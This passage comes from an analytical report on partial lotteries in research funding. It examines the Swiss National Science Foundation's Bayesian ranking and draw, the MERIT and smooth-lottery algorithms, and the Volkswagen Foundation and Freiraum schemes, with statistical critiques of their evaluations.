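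Heyard and colleagues call the 50% width of the interval "a political choice", made to keep the draws small because lotteries are controversial. Even if the model is exactly right, a proposal's true rank is about as likely to lie outside the interval as inside it. So the SNSF treats many pairs of proposals as distinguishable on rather weak evidence. With a 90% interval, far more proposals would go to the draw.

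### A worked example

Suppose a funder has five proposals and money for two, and the model estimates their quality as shown below, each with an independent error of standard deviation 0.3. The probability that proposal $k$ is better than proposal $i$ is $\Phi\big((m_k-m_i)/(0.3\sqrt{2})\big)$, where $m$ is the estimated quality and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability of being better than B is 0.92 for A, 0.41 for C, 0.05 for D and almost zero for E. B's expected rank is one plus the sum of these probabilities, or about 2.38.

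| Proposal | Estimated quality | Expected rank | Middle half of positions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.13 | 1 | Funded |
| B | 0.3 | 2.38 | 2 to 3 | Draw |
| C | 0.2 | 2.62 | 2 to 3 | Draw |
| D | −0.4 | 3.95 | 4 | Rejected |
| E | −1.0 | 4.92 | 5 | Rejected |

The provisional funding line is B's expected rank, 2.38. Only B's and C's intervals include it, so the SNSF would fund A and draw lots between B and C for the other place.

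### The test on the 2020 fellowship call

Heyard and colleagues tried the method on the February 2020 call of Postdoc.Mobility, which had 181 applications in five panels. Two referees first sorted each application. The panels then discussed 79 and had money for 32 of them. Because of the pandemic the panels met remotely, and members scored without knowing each other's scores.

The method produced a draw in only two panels. In medicine, five of the 14 proposals discussed would be funded outright, five would be rejected, and four would enter a draw for two places. The panel for science, technology, engineering and mathematics would fund four of 18, reject ten, and draw two winners from the remaining four. In the humanities, social sciences and biology, the proposals on either side of the funding line were far enough apart to need no draw. The draws would therefore decide four of the 32 awards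 and involve eight proposals, 10% of those discussed.

Small changes to the analysis can affect which proposals enter a draw. In the first version Heyard and colleagues released, the social sciences panel also had a draw, between the seventh- and eighth-ranked proposals. In the final version, seven of that panel's proposals receive funding outright.

Since nobody knows the true quality of real proposals, Heyard and colleagues also simulated 500 competitions, each with ten assessors and 50 proposals of known quality. Ranking by plain averages gave a mean squared error of 4.3, and ranking with the model gave 3.7. The model therefore reduced the typical error (the square root of these figures) only slightly, from about 2.1 places to 1.9.

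### How often the SNSF has drawn lots

After about two years, the SNSF commissioned an outside assessment of the new procedure, CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024). It found that, on average, 6% of submitted proposals had entered a draw, ranging from none to 12% depending on the scheme. The figure in the earlier trial was around 4%, according to a workshop report from the European Molecular Biology Organization (EMBO, 2022).

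CultureBase also compared the SNSF's decisions with a ranking by average score. That ranking would have funded 99.8% of the proposals that the SNSF funded outright and rejected 99.6% of those it rejected. The model mainly made the draws bigger, putting 8.2% of the proposals in this comparison into a draw, whereas plain averages would have left only 1.3% exactly tied at the funding line. The correction for severity probably matters so little because most Swiss panel members vote on most proposals, so a strict member lowers nearly all the averages by a similar amount.

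Some panel members told CultureBase that too many proposals go to the draw. Several thought that lots should decide 5–10% of funded grants and believed that the real figure was 25–33%. CultureBase calls the concern "largely unfounded" and cites the 6% average. This comparison is slightly unfair because the 6% is a share of all submissions, including those that panels never discussed. From CultureBase's table, lots seem to have decided roughly 8–10% of awards, which is at the top of the range these members found suitable. The average also hides big differences between panels. In one panel for project grants in the humanities and social sciences, only 1% of the discussed proposals entered the draw. In a fellowship panel in the same fields 29% did, so a member of that panel who remembered a figure near 30% was correct.

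More proposals enter the draw when scores cluster around the funding line or when panel members disagree about individual proposals. Of nearly 40,000 votes that CultureBase examined, 55% were a 7, 8 or 9, partly because panels had already removed the weakest proposals. One member thought it would be offensive to give a very low score to something people had worked so hard on.

### What panel members and applicants thought

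Bieri told Trentacosti that only a few applicants asked technical questions about the trial and none objected to lots as such. Panel members had more doubts, Bieri said, but came to trust the procedure with experience. These are the impressions of the funder's own staff, though.

CultureBase's evidence is more independent and somewhat less favourable. It surveyed 2,004 applicants and 175 panel members, about a quarter of those invited in each group, and interviewed 27 people. Majorities supported drawing lots at the funding line in principle, if the SNSF implemented it well. One panel member said that without a lottery "you are really going to invent arguments to reject". A minority thought that panels abdicated their responsibility by drawing lots.

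Among panel members, 70% were confident that the procedure as a whole supports a fair evaluation, but only 62% felt they understood the Bayesian ranking at least reasonably well, the lowest figure for any stage. Members also placed the least trust in the stages they understood least. Members of the SNSF's Research Council, who are closest to the final decisions, were the most sceptical. Among applicants, 52% were confident that the procedure is fair, but this figure covers the whole evaluation, and most applicants never encounter a draw.

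CultureBase did not examine whether the SNSF now funds more unconventional work, or what became of the projects. The SNSF could compare winners and losers of its draws, as New Zealand did. The comparison would cover about 8% of the 3,137 proposals in CultureBase's data, or around 250 people. That is three times the size of the New Zealand trial but well short of the roughly 700 people such a trial would need.

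### Ex post validity

In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) ask what a funder should want from a draw. They represent what the funder knows about each proposal's quality as an interval from a lower bound $\ell_i$ to an upper bound $u_i$. The interval could run from the proposal's lowest score to its highest, or come from a statistical model. One proposal "dominates" another if its interval lies entirely above the other's, but if the intervals overlap, the funder can't say which proposal is better.

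Their minimum requirement, ex post validity, is that a funder never funds a proposal while rejecting one that dominates it. In symbols, if $\ell_a > u_b$ and the funder selects $b$, it must also select $a$. "Ex post" means that the rule applies to the actual result of the draw, not just to the chances beforehand.

Drawing lots among all proposals that pass can break this rule. If all five proposals in the example above entered a draw for two places, there would be a 30% chance of funding E, the worst, and rejecting A, the best. Goldberg and colleagues think neither the funder nor the applicants would accept such a result.

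How serious this is depends on what the reviewers were asked. In New Zealand they only vote yes or no, so the council has little evidence that one passing proposal dominates another. Shared bias among reviewers is a more important problem here. One proposal dominates another when the evidence from reviewers clearly favours it, so reviewers who share a bias can make the wrong proposal dominate. Ex post validity then requires the funder to follow their judgement.

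### A draw designed for the worst case

Goldberg and colleagues also question the usual rationale for the Swiss draw. They prove that a funder that fully trusts a Bayesian model never gains expected quality by randomizing. In the five-proposal example, the model gives B a 59% probability of being truly among the best two, and C 41%. Funding B outright is therefore more likely to pick a top-two proposal than a draw between B and C, which would do so 50% of the time.

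This seems right, but the objection isn't decisive, because the SNSF has other reasons for drawing lots, such as sparing panels long arguments over tiny differences and the biased decisions these can produce. The proof does show that uncertainty alone doesn't justify a lottery. A funder must also doubt the model or care about something besides expected quality.

Goldberg and colleagues choose to doubt the model. In their approach, the funder uses only the order of the intervals and treats every ranking that is consistent with them as possible. It then picks each proposal's chance of selection, $p_i$, to do as well as possible under the least favourable ranking:

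$$\max_{p}\ \min_{\sigma}\ \sum_{i} p_i\,\mathbf{1}\{\sigma(i)\le k\}$$

Here $\sigma(i)$ is the rank of proposal $i$ in a possible ranking $\sigma$, the chances add up to $k$, and the sum is the expected number of true top-$k$ proposals the funder selects. When B and C overlap, funding A and B guarantees only one of the true top two, because C might be better than B. Funding A and tossing a coin between B and C guarantees 1.5 on average, so a cautious funder would randomize.

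The number of possible rankings is enormous in a real competition, so the algorithm, called MERIT, never lists them all. It works roughly like this:

1. Set the chance to zero for any proposal that at least $k$ others dominate, and to one for any proposal that is certain to be in the top $k$.
2. Find the best chances for the remaining proposals while ignoring the worst-case requirement.
3. Search for a possible ranking under which these chances do worse than promised. If there is one, add it as a constraint and solve again. Repeat until no such ranking exists.
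4. Wherever one proposal dominates another, shift chance from the weaker to the stronger until the stronger is certain to win or the weaker is certain to lose. This ensures ex post validity and does not reduce the worst-case result.
5. Draw the winners with the resulting chances.

MERIT took less than five minutes on a laptop, even with more than 11,000 candidates. Unlike the Swiss rule, it can give proposals different chances in the draw.

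Goldberg and colleagues tested MERIT in two ways. They first simulated reviews from the kind of model the SNSF uses, with 350 proposals and ten reviewers who each scored 80 of them. MERIT, the Swiss rule and strict ranking by the model's estimates did about equally well at finding the truly best third, and ranking by raw averages did much worse. Reviewers' severity matters more here than in Switzerland, because each reviewer saw less than a quarter of the proposals. They then compared the methods' worst-case results on real scores from the SNSF and two machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025. MERIT always did best, as expected of a method that maximizes this measure. Its guaranteed share of the top candidates was up to 0.19 higher than the Swiss rule's.

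On the 353 Swiss project proposals, the choice of intervals affected the size of the draw far more than the choice of algorithm. Under the Swiss rule, 28.0% of proposals were funded outright and 3.7% went to a draw, compared with 28.3% and 3.4% under MERIT. When Goldberg and colleagues dropped the Bayesian model and let each missing score take any value on the scale, 26.9% went to the draw under either algorithm, and nearly all of those would have won. A funder that wants to change how much is decided by chance should therefore focus on how it builds the intervals.

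Oddly, a bigger budget can also reduce a proposal's chance of funding under both methods. Suppose that proposals 1 and 2 could each be the best of four. With one award, each has a chance of 1/2. With two awards, proposal 1 is sure to be in the top two, but 2, 3 and 4 could each take the other place, so proposal 2's chance falls to 1/3. With the actual Swiss scores, raising the number of awards from 89 to 90 cut some proposals' chances from 75% to 52% under the Swiss rule.

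### Smooth lotteries

A proposal's chance of funding jumps at the edges of the draw group. In the five-proposal example, if C's estimated quality slowly declines, C keeps its 50% chance until the probability that it belongs in the top two drops below 25%. Its interval then no longer reaches the funding line, and its chance falls to zero. The drop is larger under strict ranking, from 100% to zero, but tiny score differences still matter at the edges of the group, and reducing their influence was one of the main reasons to hold a draw.

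In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026), the same team measured these jumps. They simulated selecting 10% of accepted papers at NeurIPS and ICLR for talks, and searched for the one-point change in one review that would most alter the chances of selection. At each conference, that change could shift a paper's chance by more than 0.3 under both MERIT and the Swiss rule. This is the worst case among thousands of reviews, and most one-point changes would have a far smaller effect.

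Their alternative is the Clipped Linear Lottery, in which a proposal's chance rises in a straight line with its score:

$$p_i = \min\{1,\ \max\{0,\ w\,u_i + b\}\}$$

Here $u_i$ is the proposal's overall score, such as the average of its reviews, and no longer the top of an interval. The funder chooses the slope $w$, then sets $b$ so that the chances add up to the number of awards. With a slope of 1 and estimated quality as the score, the five proposals have chances of 100%, 55%, 45%, 0% and 0%. If C's score drops by 0.1, its chance falls to 40% and B's rises to 60%.

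The guarantee is that the chances of all proposals together change by at most $L$ times the total change in review scores, where scores run from 0 to 1 and $L$ is a number that the funder picks:

$$\sum_i |p_i-p_i'| \le L \sum_{i,j} |X_{ij}-X_{ij}'|$$

Here $X_{ij}$ is reviewer $j$'s score for proposal $i$, and primes mark values after the change. If each proposal gets $r$ reviews and its scores are averaged, the funder gets this guarantee by setting $w = Lr/2$. We divide by two because any chance of funding that one proposal gains is lost by others, so the total counts it twice.

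Smoothness costs some quality, since the funder sometimes passes over a higher-scoring proposal. Goldberg and colleagues prove that with $k$ awards and $n$ proposals, the expected loss in total score compared with strict ranking is at most

$$\frac{k(1-k/n)}{2Lr}$$

They also prove that, unless $L$ is very small, no rule with the same guarantee can improve on this worst-case figure by more than a factor of $1-k/n$. So for a funder that wants smoothness, this simple rule is close to the best available.

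Suppose a panel of ten members votes from 1 to 9 on 100 proposals, with 30 awards and $L=1$. One member changing one vote by one point could then change a proposal's chance of funding by at most about 6 percentage points, and the average score of the funded proposals would be at most 0.28 points lower than under strict ranking. However, the chance of funding would rise from zero to one over a range of 1.6 points in the average score, and Swiss scores bunch so tightly that this range would contain a large share of the proposals. CultureBase found that between 16% and 57% of average scores lay within half a point of the funding line, depending on the scheme and field. Panel members who object to a draw that decides more than a tenth of awards would probably object to this one. A funder can shrink the draw by choosing a larger $L$, but then single votes matter more.

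Smoothness can also conflict with ex post validity. If the intervals are very narrow and none overlap, ex post validity requires a strict ranking, so a tiny change in scores can swap a winner and a loser. Goldberg and colleagues suggest either widening the intervals until the conflict disappears or enforcing validity and accepting a weaker guarantee of smoothness. They have not studied how reviewers or applicants would respond to a smooth lottery.

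### Why none of this corrects a shared bias

The Swiss model can detect a strict assessor because other assessors scored the same proposals more generously. It has no such comparison for a penalty that every assessor applies. If all assessors take $b$ points off unconventional proposals, as in the first section's formula for scores, the estimate of $\theta_i$ for an unconventional proposal approaches its merit minus $b$. The scores would be the same if unconventional proposals really were worse by $b$.

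Drawing lots only among proposals near the funding line barely helps unconventional ones either. In the earlier example of 100 equally good proposals, 20 of them unconventional, with money for 20 and the same penalty, strict ranking gives the unconventional proposals about 1.3 awards. If the funder instead awards 16 grants by rank and draws lots among the next eight proposals for the other four, the unconventional ones still get about 1.3. If it awards only ten by rank and draws among the next 20 for the other ten, they get about 1.4. A draw among all 54 proposals that passed gave them more than two. The simulations by Feliciani and colleagues show a similar pattern.

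So Bieri's hope, expressed to Trentacosti, that lots might help projects that ordinary review considers too risky seems optimistic for this design. Lots could help a risky project that already scores close to the line. A smooth lottery has a similar limit. It caps how much one hostile reviewer can hurt a proposal or one enthusiast can help it, but if all reviewers mark a proposal down, its chance of funding falls with its score.

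To correct a shared bias, a funder needs information from outside the scores. Goldberg and colleagues briefly mention building intervals from controlled experiments that estimate how strongly reviewers are prejudiced against, for example, highly original ideas. Suppose each of the five proposals has an interval of 0.2 on either side of its estimate, so that D's runs from −0.6 to −0.2. If D is unconventional and the funder thinks reviewers may have marked it down by up to 0.7, D's interval should extend up to 0.5. It would then overlap with those of B and C, and MERIT, which previously gave D no chance at the second award, would give each of the three a one-in-three chance.

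This is probably the most promising idea in the formal work for protecting unconventional proposals, but Goldberg and colleagues did not test it, and the Swiss model includes nothing like it. The funder would need to know the size of the penalty, which even the best-known experiment did not establish precisely. It would also have to decide which proposals count as unconventional, and applicants would quickly learn to describe theirs that way.

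## A draw after the jury and a draw before review: two German foundations

The Swiss draw can't help a proposal that reviewers have placed well below the funding line. Two German foundations left much more to chance. The Volkswagen Foundation, a private research funder, drew lots among all the proposals its jury considered fundable. The Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education, which distributes government money for university teaching, drew lots before any reviewer had read a proposal.

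### How "Experiment!" chose its projects

The Volkswagen Foundation's "Experiment!" scheme ran for eight rounds between 2013 and 2021 and funded risky ideas in the natural sciences, life sciences and engineering. *Riskante Forschung und teilrandomisierte Begutachtungsverfahren* (Röbbecke and Simon, 2023) describes its rules. Anyone with a doctorate and a job at a German university or research institute could apply for up to €120,000 over at most 18 months. Applicants sent an anonymous outline of no more than three pages, plus one page assessing their own project. The idea had to be completely new, so the Foundation did not want preliminary results, and it accepted failure as an outcome.

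Foundation staff first removed unsuitable applications, and a jury of eight to ten scientists from several countries discussed the rest. The Foundation chose generalists as jurors, kept their names secret and asked for no outside reviews. Each juror also had one wild card, which they could use to override the others on a proposal the jury could not agree on.

Until 2016 the jury chose every winner. In 2017 the Foundation roughly doubled the number of awards and chose about half of the winners by lot.

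| Round | Selection | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Jury | 704 | 13 | 1.8% |
| 2014 | Jury | 630 | 19 | 3.0% |
| 2015 | Jury | 425 | 17 | 4.0% |
| 2016 | Jury | 544 | 18 | 3.3% |
| 2017 | Jury and draw | 594 | 29 | 4.9% |
| 2018 | Jury and draw | 645 | 37 | 5.7% |
| 2019 | Jury and draw | 685 | 33 | 4.8% |
| 2021 | Jury and draw | 824 | 18 | 2.2% |
| Total | | 5,051 | 184 | 3.6% |

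The Foundation itself counts 183 grants. The difference is probably due to the one 2017 winner who turned down the money, whom Röbbecke and Simon (2020) mention in an interim article.

Applications rose after the draw began, but they had been higher in 2013 than in any of the next six rounds, and an applicant's chance of winning also rose in 2017. The scheme therefore shows no clear sign of the surge in applications that followed the British Academy's switch to a draw.

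### What went into the drum

Accounts differ on whether the jury's picks took part in the draw. *Sollten Förderentscheidungen partiell durch Lotterien ersetzt werden?* (Mutz, Wolbring and Daniel, 2023) discusses one classification according to which they bypassed it. Röbbecke and Simon's description is ambiguous.

The numbers from the first draw, reported in Walsweer's *Give Chance a Chance*, show that the jury's picks also went into the lottery. Staff shortlisted 119 of the 594 applications in 2017. The jury rejected 34 of these and picked 17 for funding, including one that a juror pushed through with a wild card. Then 85 proposals went into a real lottery drum. That is the whole shortlist minus the 34 rejections, so the jury's 17 picks must have been among them. Staff drew 17 numbers, five of which belonged to proposals the jury had already picked, so the draw added 12 winners and brought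 the total to 29. (Chance alone would produce an overlap of 3.4 on average.) Knoke, in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum*, also describes the picks as going into the drum.

Because the draw included the jury's picks, the drawn projects were a random sample of everything the jury considered fundable, which an evaluator would want when comparing a jury with a draw. Including the picks made little difference to the other proposals' chances. Each of the 68 that the jury had passed but not picked had a 20% chance of being drawn, compared with about 18% if the Foundation had left the picks out and drawn 12 winners from the 68.

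The jury set a lenient pass mark, and 71% of the proposals it saw went into the drum. Staff were much stricter. They made 475 of the 509 rejections before the draw, so only 14% of all applications reached the drum, compared with 22% in New Zealand. Mutz and colleagues question whether staff can sort applications consistently enough. It is also unclear whether staff favour or penalize unconventional ideas. They were looking for risky projects and are probably less attached to a field's accepted approaches than its specialists are. But they also checked whether each outline was coherent, and a very unusual idea may not look coherent to someone outside the field.

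For proposals that got past the staff, the draw dealt with two problems that Walsweer describes. A jury of about ten people could not cover all of the natural and life sciences and engineering, so proposals from small fields sometimes had no strong advocate. Other proposals divided the jury so sharply that it could hardly decide. Both kinds would usually have lost under the old rules, but after 2017 they needed only to be acceptable to enter the draw. According to DORA's *Insights on Partial Randomization in Research Funding*, a report of a 2025 talk to funders by the scheme's director, Ulrike Bischler, small fields won a share of grants closer to their share of applications once the draw began.

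### Short, anonymous proposals

The scheme used short, anonymous outlines for four years before it added a draw, and the outlines are a remedy in their own right. They could protect unconventional work because reviewers who do not know who the applicant is cannot favour someone with a long list of publications in the field. Reviewers also expect no preliminary results, so they would not mark down an untried idea for lacking them, as an ordinary panel might.

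In Röbbecke and Simon's survey of grantees, 89% were very satisfied with the amount of work the application took, and 73% with the anonymity. In interviews, grantees often compared the scheme with the German Research Foundation, Germany's main public research funder. One engineer said a proposal there took 20 to 30 pages and so much preliminary work that it would fail without a string of publications on the topic. A life scientist admitted adding a safe component to every project for ordinary funders, and applying for something slightly different from the research the applicant intended to do.

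The interviewers also asked grantees whether one of the well-known public funders would have paid for their project. In the Volkswagen Foundation's *High level of acceptance for project selection by lot*, Simon recalls that they unanimously said no. Yet 72% of respondents to the 2019 survey had already won outside funding. The grantees' answer is the closest the evaluation comes to evidence that the scheme funded work that ordinary review would have rejected, but they were guessing how other reviewers would have reacted.

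There is good reason to doubt that anonymity does much to reduce conservative bias. The experiment by Boudreau and colleagues also used short proposals and hid the applicants' names, and evaluators still gave the most novel proposals lower scores. Anonymity can only remove a penalty that depends on who the applicant is, so reviewers who distrust the idea itself will still distrust it.

"Experiment!" differed from that competition by using generalist jurors and telling them to look for risk. Either change could reduce the penalty. A generalist has less invested in the accepted view of a field, but may also be worse at spotting an idea that specialists know is wrong. Nobody has tested which effect is larger.

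Grantees' descriptions of their own projects suggest the selection worked at least partly as intended. Over 80% said their project opened up new methods, and about two thirds said it challenged accepted knowledge in their field. But applicants had to make such claims to win a grant, and the survey has no comparable figures for projects under ordinary schemes.

### Who won before and after 2017

Röbbecke and Simon evaluated the scheme for the Foundation. They invited all 165 grantees from 2013 to 2019 to take an online survey, and 123 (75%) responded. They also interviewed 37 grantees, 14 of them twice. They lacked the resources to survey rejected applicants, although they think the results would have been informative.

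Knoke, summarising their final report, writes that women submitted one in six winning proposals before 2017 and one in four afterwards. Röbbecke and Simon's survey has the same proportions: women were 8 of the 48 respondents who won before the draw began and 19 of the 75 who won afterwards. The difference is about 9 percentage points, but it could easily be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6 points to a rise of 23.

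Knoke explains the rise in women's share by saying that the draw helped early-career researchers, who are more likely than professors to be women. This can account for only part of the rise. Among respondents, the share of postdocs and junior professors grew from about 42% to 47%. Even if every extra early-career winner had been a woman who replaced a man, women's share would have risen by only five points.

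The change in age looks larger, but the timing of the surveys may explain some of it. About 29% of respondents from the jury-only rounds were under 40, compared with 49% from the later ones. Röbbecke and Simon surveyed everyone from the 2013 to 2016 rounds in 2018, up to five years after their awards, but contacted later winners after about one year. If respondents gave their age at the time of the survey, the earlier group would look older even if both groups had been the same age when they won.

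All of these comparisons also mix the effect of the draw with the effect of doubling the awards. (Anonymity and short outlines are less of a problem, because both were in place throughout.) If the Foundation had asked the jury for 12 more picks in 2017 instead of drawing them, those picks might have included more women, more young researchers and more unusual topics than the first 17. The draw's contribution is the difference between the 12 winners it added and the 12 that the jury would have chosen next, but the jury never named those 12. A better test would compare women's share among the drawn winners with their share among the jury's picks in the same rounds. Röbbecke and Simon compare the two periods instead.

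### What grantees thought of the draw

Knoke's summary reports that 84% of grantees thought the procedure encourages risky applications. Mutz and colleagues take the same figure from the interim article and say it came from only 25 people, all winners in the 2017 round. In the full survey of 123 grantees, 77% agreed. Other favourable figures were also lower in the full survey: 85% instead of 92% thought that lots promote equal opportunity, and 74% instead of 80% thought that they give risky research a better chance.

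Even the 77% is weak evidence about what applicants do. The question was about draws in general, and 48 of the 123 respondents had won their grants before the scheme used one. Everyone who answered had also received up to €120,000 from the funder. Evidence about behaviour would have to come from the applications. For example, independent readers who didn't know the year of each outline could rate how unconventional those from 2016 and 2018 were.

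The grantees also had reservations about the draw. About 70% saw a risk that it would select weaker projects, and 53% thought that winning by lot might bring less prestige. In interviews, several said they would accept a draw only after a check on quality. One professor regretted getting no assessment of the proposal, because senior scientists rarely hear honest criticism. The Foundation did not publish which projects had won by lot. Simon told Knoke that the lack of stigma owed a lot to the Foundation's reputation, and that researchers would probably have viewed a draw by a smaller funder differently.

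### The jury's picks compared with the drawn projects

"Experiment!" could in principle make the comparison that was impossible in New Zealand, between a draw and a panel's own choice from the same pool. Let $Y(1)$ again be what a project would produce with the grant. Because the drum contained everything the jury considered fundable, comparing the jury's picks with the drawn projects estimates

$$E[\,Y(1)\mid \text{picked by the jury}\,]-E[\,Y(1)\mid \text{passed by the jury}\,]$$

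or how much better the jury chose than a lottery would have. If the difference is zero, the jury's final choice among fundable proposals achieved nothing on that measure.

The Foundation found no difference between the two groups. Bischler told Knoke that 60% of projects in each group led to publications, and concluded that the scheme had not achieved diversity and fairness "at the price of a reduction in quality". According to DORA's report, patents, later funding and career effects were also very similar.

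This conclusion is too strong for so few projects. The four rounds with a draw made 117 awards, or about 58 per group. If 60% of each group published, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.4}{58}+\frac{0.6\times0.4}{58}}\approx 0.09$$

and the 95% confidence interval is about 18 percentage points either way. The data are therefore consistent with the jury's picks being much more likely to lead to a publication, or much less likely. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50%, an evaluator would need about 385 projects in each group, which would take the scheme over 20 years at the pace of 2017 to 2019. Mutz and colleagues had warned that 30 to 40 grants a year were probably too few for reliable statistics.

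The true uncertainty is probably even larger. Knoke gives neither the number of projects behind the 60% nor the time allowed for publication. If the figure comes only from the 75 survey respondents who won in the draw years, the margin grows to about 22 points. The groups also overlapped, since five of the 17 projects drawn in 2017 were jury picks too. If the Foundation counted these projects in both groups, it made the groups look more alike than they were. If it counted them only as jury picks, the drawn group was smaller than half.

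Publication is also a poor measure for this scheme, as Röbbecke and Simon said during the evaluation, because papers often appear long after an 18-month grant and a risky project can fail but still be useful for later research. Safe projects often produce papers more reliably than bold ones, so if the draw had let in bolder projects, it might have lowered the publication rate at first. Equal rates could even mean that the drawn projects were no bolder than the jury's. The Foundation had originally intended the evaluation to examine whether the jury and the draw each identify groundbreaking ideas, which publication rates don't measure.

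Mutz and colleagues propose a more ambitious design, in which an evaluator would measure researchers' output several times, before and after the decision. The evaluator would track both those the jury funded or turned down and those the draw funded or passed over. The draw would give an unbiased estimate of the effect of funding, and the evaluator could check whether statistically adjusting the jury's decisions gives the same result. Mutz and colleagues also recommend defining success before the first call for proposals, which the Foundation had not done.

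In 2017 alone, 56 proposals passed the scheme's jury but received no grant, more than lost the New Zealand draw in seven years. If the other rounds were similar, over 200 fundable proposals lost between 2017 and 2021. Following the applicants would have shown how many of their ideas were funded elsewhere and how many were dropped.

### Freiraum: a draw before review

The Foundation for Innovation in Higher Education put the draw before peer review. Its Freiraum ("open space") scheme funds new ideas in university teaching rather than research. Over 280,000 people at German universities were eligible, from doctoral students to professors and managers. Luebber, Krach and colleagues evaluated the scheme in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation* (2025). Luebber had already argued for the design in a 2023 commentary, *Rethink funding by putting the lottery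 first*. The Danish Villum Foundation uses a very similar design.

In 2024 Freiraum had €50 million to award, in grants of up to €400,000 for two years. Applicants first submitted an expression of interest of at most 1,500 characters. Staff checked 6,033 of these for eligibility, removed near-duplicates from the same group, and entered 5,792 in the draw. The 500 winners had seven weeks to write a full proposal of up to 9,000 characters, and 461 did so. Two academics and a student reviewed each proposal, and a committee used the reviews to choose 152 for funding.

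An eligible applicant therefore had a 9% chance of being drawn. Those who then submitted a full proposal had a 33% chance in review. In a conventional competition with the same budget, everyone would have had to write a full proposal for a chance of about 3% or 4%.

Freiraum holds its draw without reviewers sorting the applications first, in line with Shaw's suggestion for fairer lotteries. But reviewers then reject two thirds of the full proposals, so a conservative panel keeps most of its power.

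### Where the savings come from

Luebber and colleagues estimate that the 2024 round cost €4.19 million in working time, and that ordinary review would have cost €13.13 million, over a quarter of the money awarded. They surveyed applicants and reviewers about their hours and then simulated each procedure 1,000 times. For ordinary review, each simulation went like this:

1. Take the 6,033 people who sent an expression of interest. Decide at random whether each would have written a full proposal, using survey answers about how likely they were to do so.
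2. For each who would, draw the hours of work from the survey. Applicants reported 39 hours on average for a full proposal, and their collaborators 33.
3. Add two academic reviewers at about 1.9 hours each, and charge all hours at €40. Add €15 for a student reviewer.
4. Add the foundation's own staff costs.

The simulation of the actual scheme was similar, with 6,033 short expressions of interest and 500 full proposals.

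The estimate for ordinary review depends heavily on how many people would have submitted full proposals. On these averages a full proposal costs about €3,050 to write and review, so €13.13 million implies roughly 4,200 of them. Ordinary review would have been cheaper than the draw if fewer than about 1,350 people had submitted one. That is under a quarter of those who expressed interest, and it seems unlikely that all the others would have been put off. But people were not reminded that only 4% would win before they were asked whether they would have sent a full proposal, and people often overestimate how much work they would have done. The 72-hour figure comes from a survey answered by only 82 of the 461 people who wrote full proposals. They already knew they had about a one-in-three chance, and applicants with a much smaller chance might put in less effort.

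Most of the cost of the draw came from the short expressions of interest, which nobody judged for quality. Applicants and collaborators together spent 10.7 hours on each one, which adds up to about €2.6 million, over 60% of the total. Applicants presumably spent much of that time working out the idea, since a later full proposal had to match it.

Nearly all of the saving comes from asking for a short text first and a full proposal from only a few people, as "Experiment!" would also suggest. The draw itself saves very little. If two reviewers had each spent 15 minutes on every eligible expression of interest and chosen the best 500, this would have added about €0.12 million at €40 an hour, under 3% of the total. A funder that cares only about cost could therefore use the short text without a lottery, though applicants would probably spend longer on a text that reviewers were going to judge.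 The case for drawing lots at this stage has to be that reviewers cannot choose well from 1,500 characters, or that they would choose unfairly.

### Women's share and the comparison year

In Freiraum's first round, in 2022, the foundation accepted full proposals in the order they arrived, closed the portal after 600, and sent them to reviewers. This process was neither a lottery nor ordinary review. Luebber and colleagues compare the two later rounds with this one.

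| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry | First come, first served | Draw | Draw |
| Expressions of interest | None | 4,918 | 6,033 |
| Applicants with full proposals | 655 | 481 | 461 |
| Applicants funded | 234 | 174 | 152 |
| Women among initial applicants | 40.8% | 44.7% | 45.1% |
| Women among those funded | 38.0% | 46.6% | 47.4% |

Women's share of awards rose by about nine percentage points, but the evidence is weaker than the article's title suggests. Luebber and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which count only a change in the expected direction, because they assumed that a lottery would not reduce women's share. The results for awards are just significant on that basis, with p-values of 0.047 and 0.043, but both would be about 0.09 with the more usual two-tailed test. The rise in applications is better supported.

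The comparison year is a bigger problem because a race to submit a full proposal favours people who can drop their other work at short notice. Women with caring duties or insecure contracts may be less able to do this. The results suggest that a short text and a draw are more open to women than a race is, but they do not show how either would compare with an ordinary call that gives everyone two months to write.

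The draw can't explain the whole rise in awards either. In 2022 women's share of awards was 0.93 times their share of applications. At the same ratio, their larger share of applications in 2024 would have given them 42% of awards, but they received 47%. The other five percentage points arose after people had applied. A fair draw favours neither women nor men, so the difference could be due to luck or to the reviews, which went from one academic reviewer per proposal in 2022 to two from 2023.

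### Opinions about a draw before review

When Luebber and colleagues asked applicants to choose between this design and ordinary review with the same number of winners, 49.6% preferred the draw and 47.8% preferred ordinary review. Reviewers split 52% to 48%, often with strong views on one side or the other.

On workload, 84% of applicants favoured the draw, but only 35% thought it was the fairer procedure, 33% thought it gave them personally a better chance, and 25% thought it would fund better projects. Since both procedures had the same number of winners, the average applicant's chance was the same under each. Many applicants apparently thought that reviewers would rank them above average. This fits the possible explanation for the reactions at Leeds, that a draw puts off people who expect a panel to favour them. The survey reached only people who had entered, so it would have missed anyone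 the draw put off completely. Its response rate was 16%.

### What the draw costs in quality

A draw before review is as likely to eliminate a good proposal as a bad one. Luebber and colleagues reply that ordinary review makes mistakes too, so the loss depends on how accurate that review is. They also point out that reviewers found the proposals about as good as they had expected, with an average of 46 on a scale from 0 (worse than expected) to 100 (better). That is only mildly reassuring, because reviewers may have expected little from proposals chosen by lot.

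A simple model gives a rough idea of the loss. Suppose that quality and review scores follow bell curves and have a correlation of $\rho$. If reviewers select the best-scored fraction $p$ of proposals, the winners' average quality is above the average of all applicants by

$$\rho\,\frac{\phi(z_p)}{p}$$

standard deviations, where $\phi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $z_p$ is the point that a fraction $p$ of scores exceed. Choosing the top 2.5% of about 6,000 proposals gives $2.34\rho$. Drawing 500 at random and choosing the top 30% of those gives $1.16\rho$. So the draw halves the benefit of review, however accurate the reviewers are. If $\rho$ is 0.5, the winners are 0.58 standard deviations above average instead of 1.17. If $\rho$ is only 0.2, the loss shrinks to about a quarter of a standard deviation.

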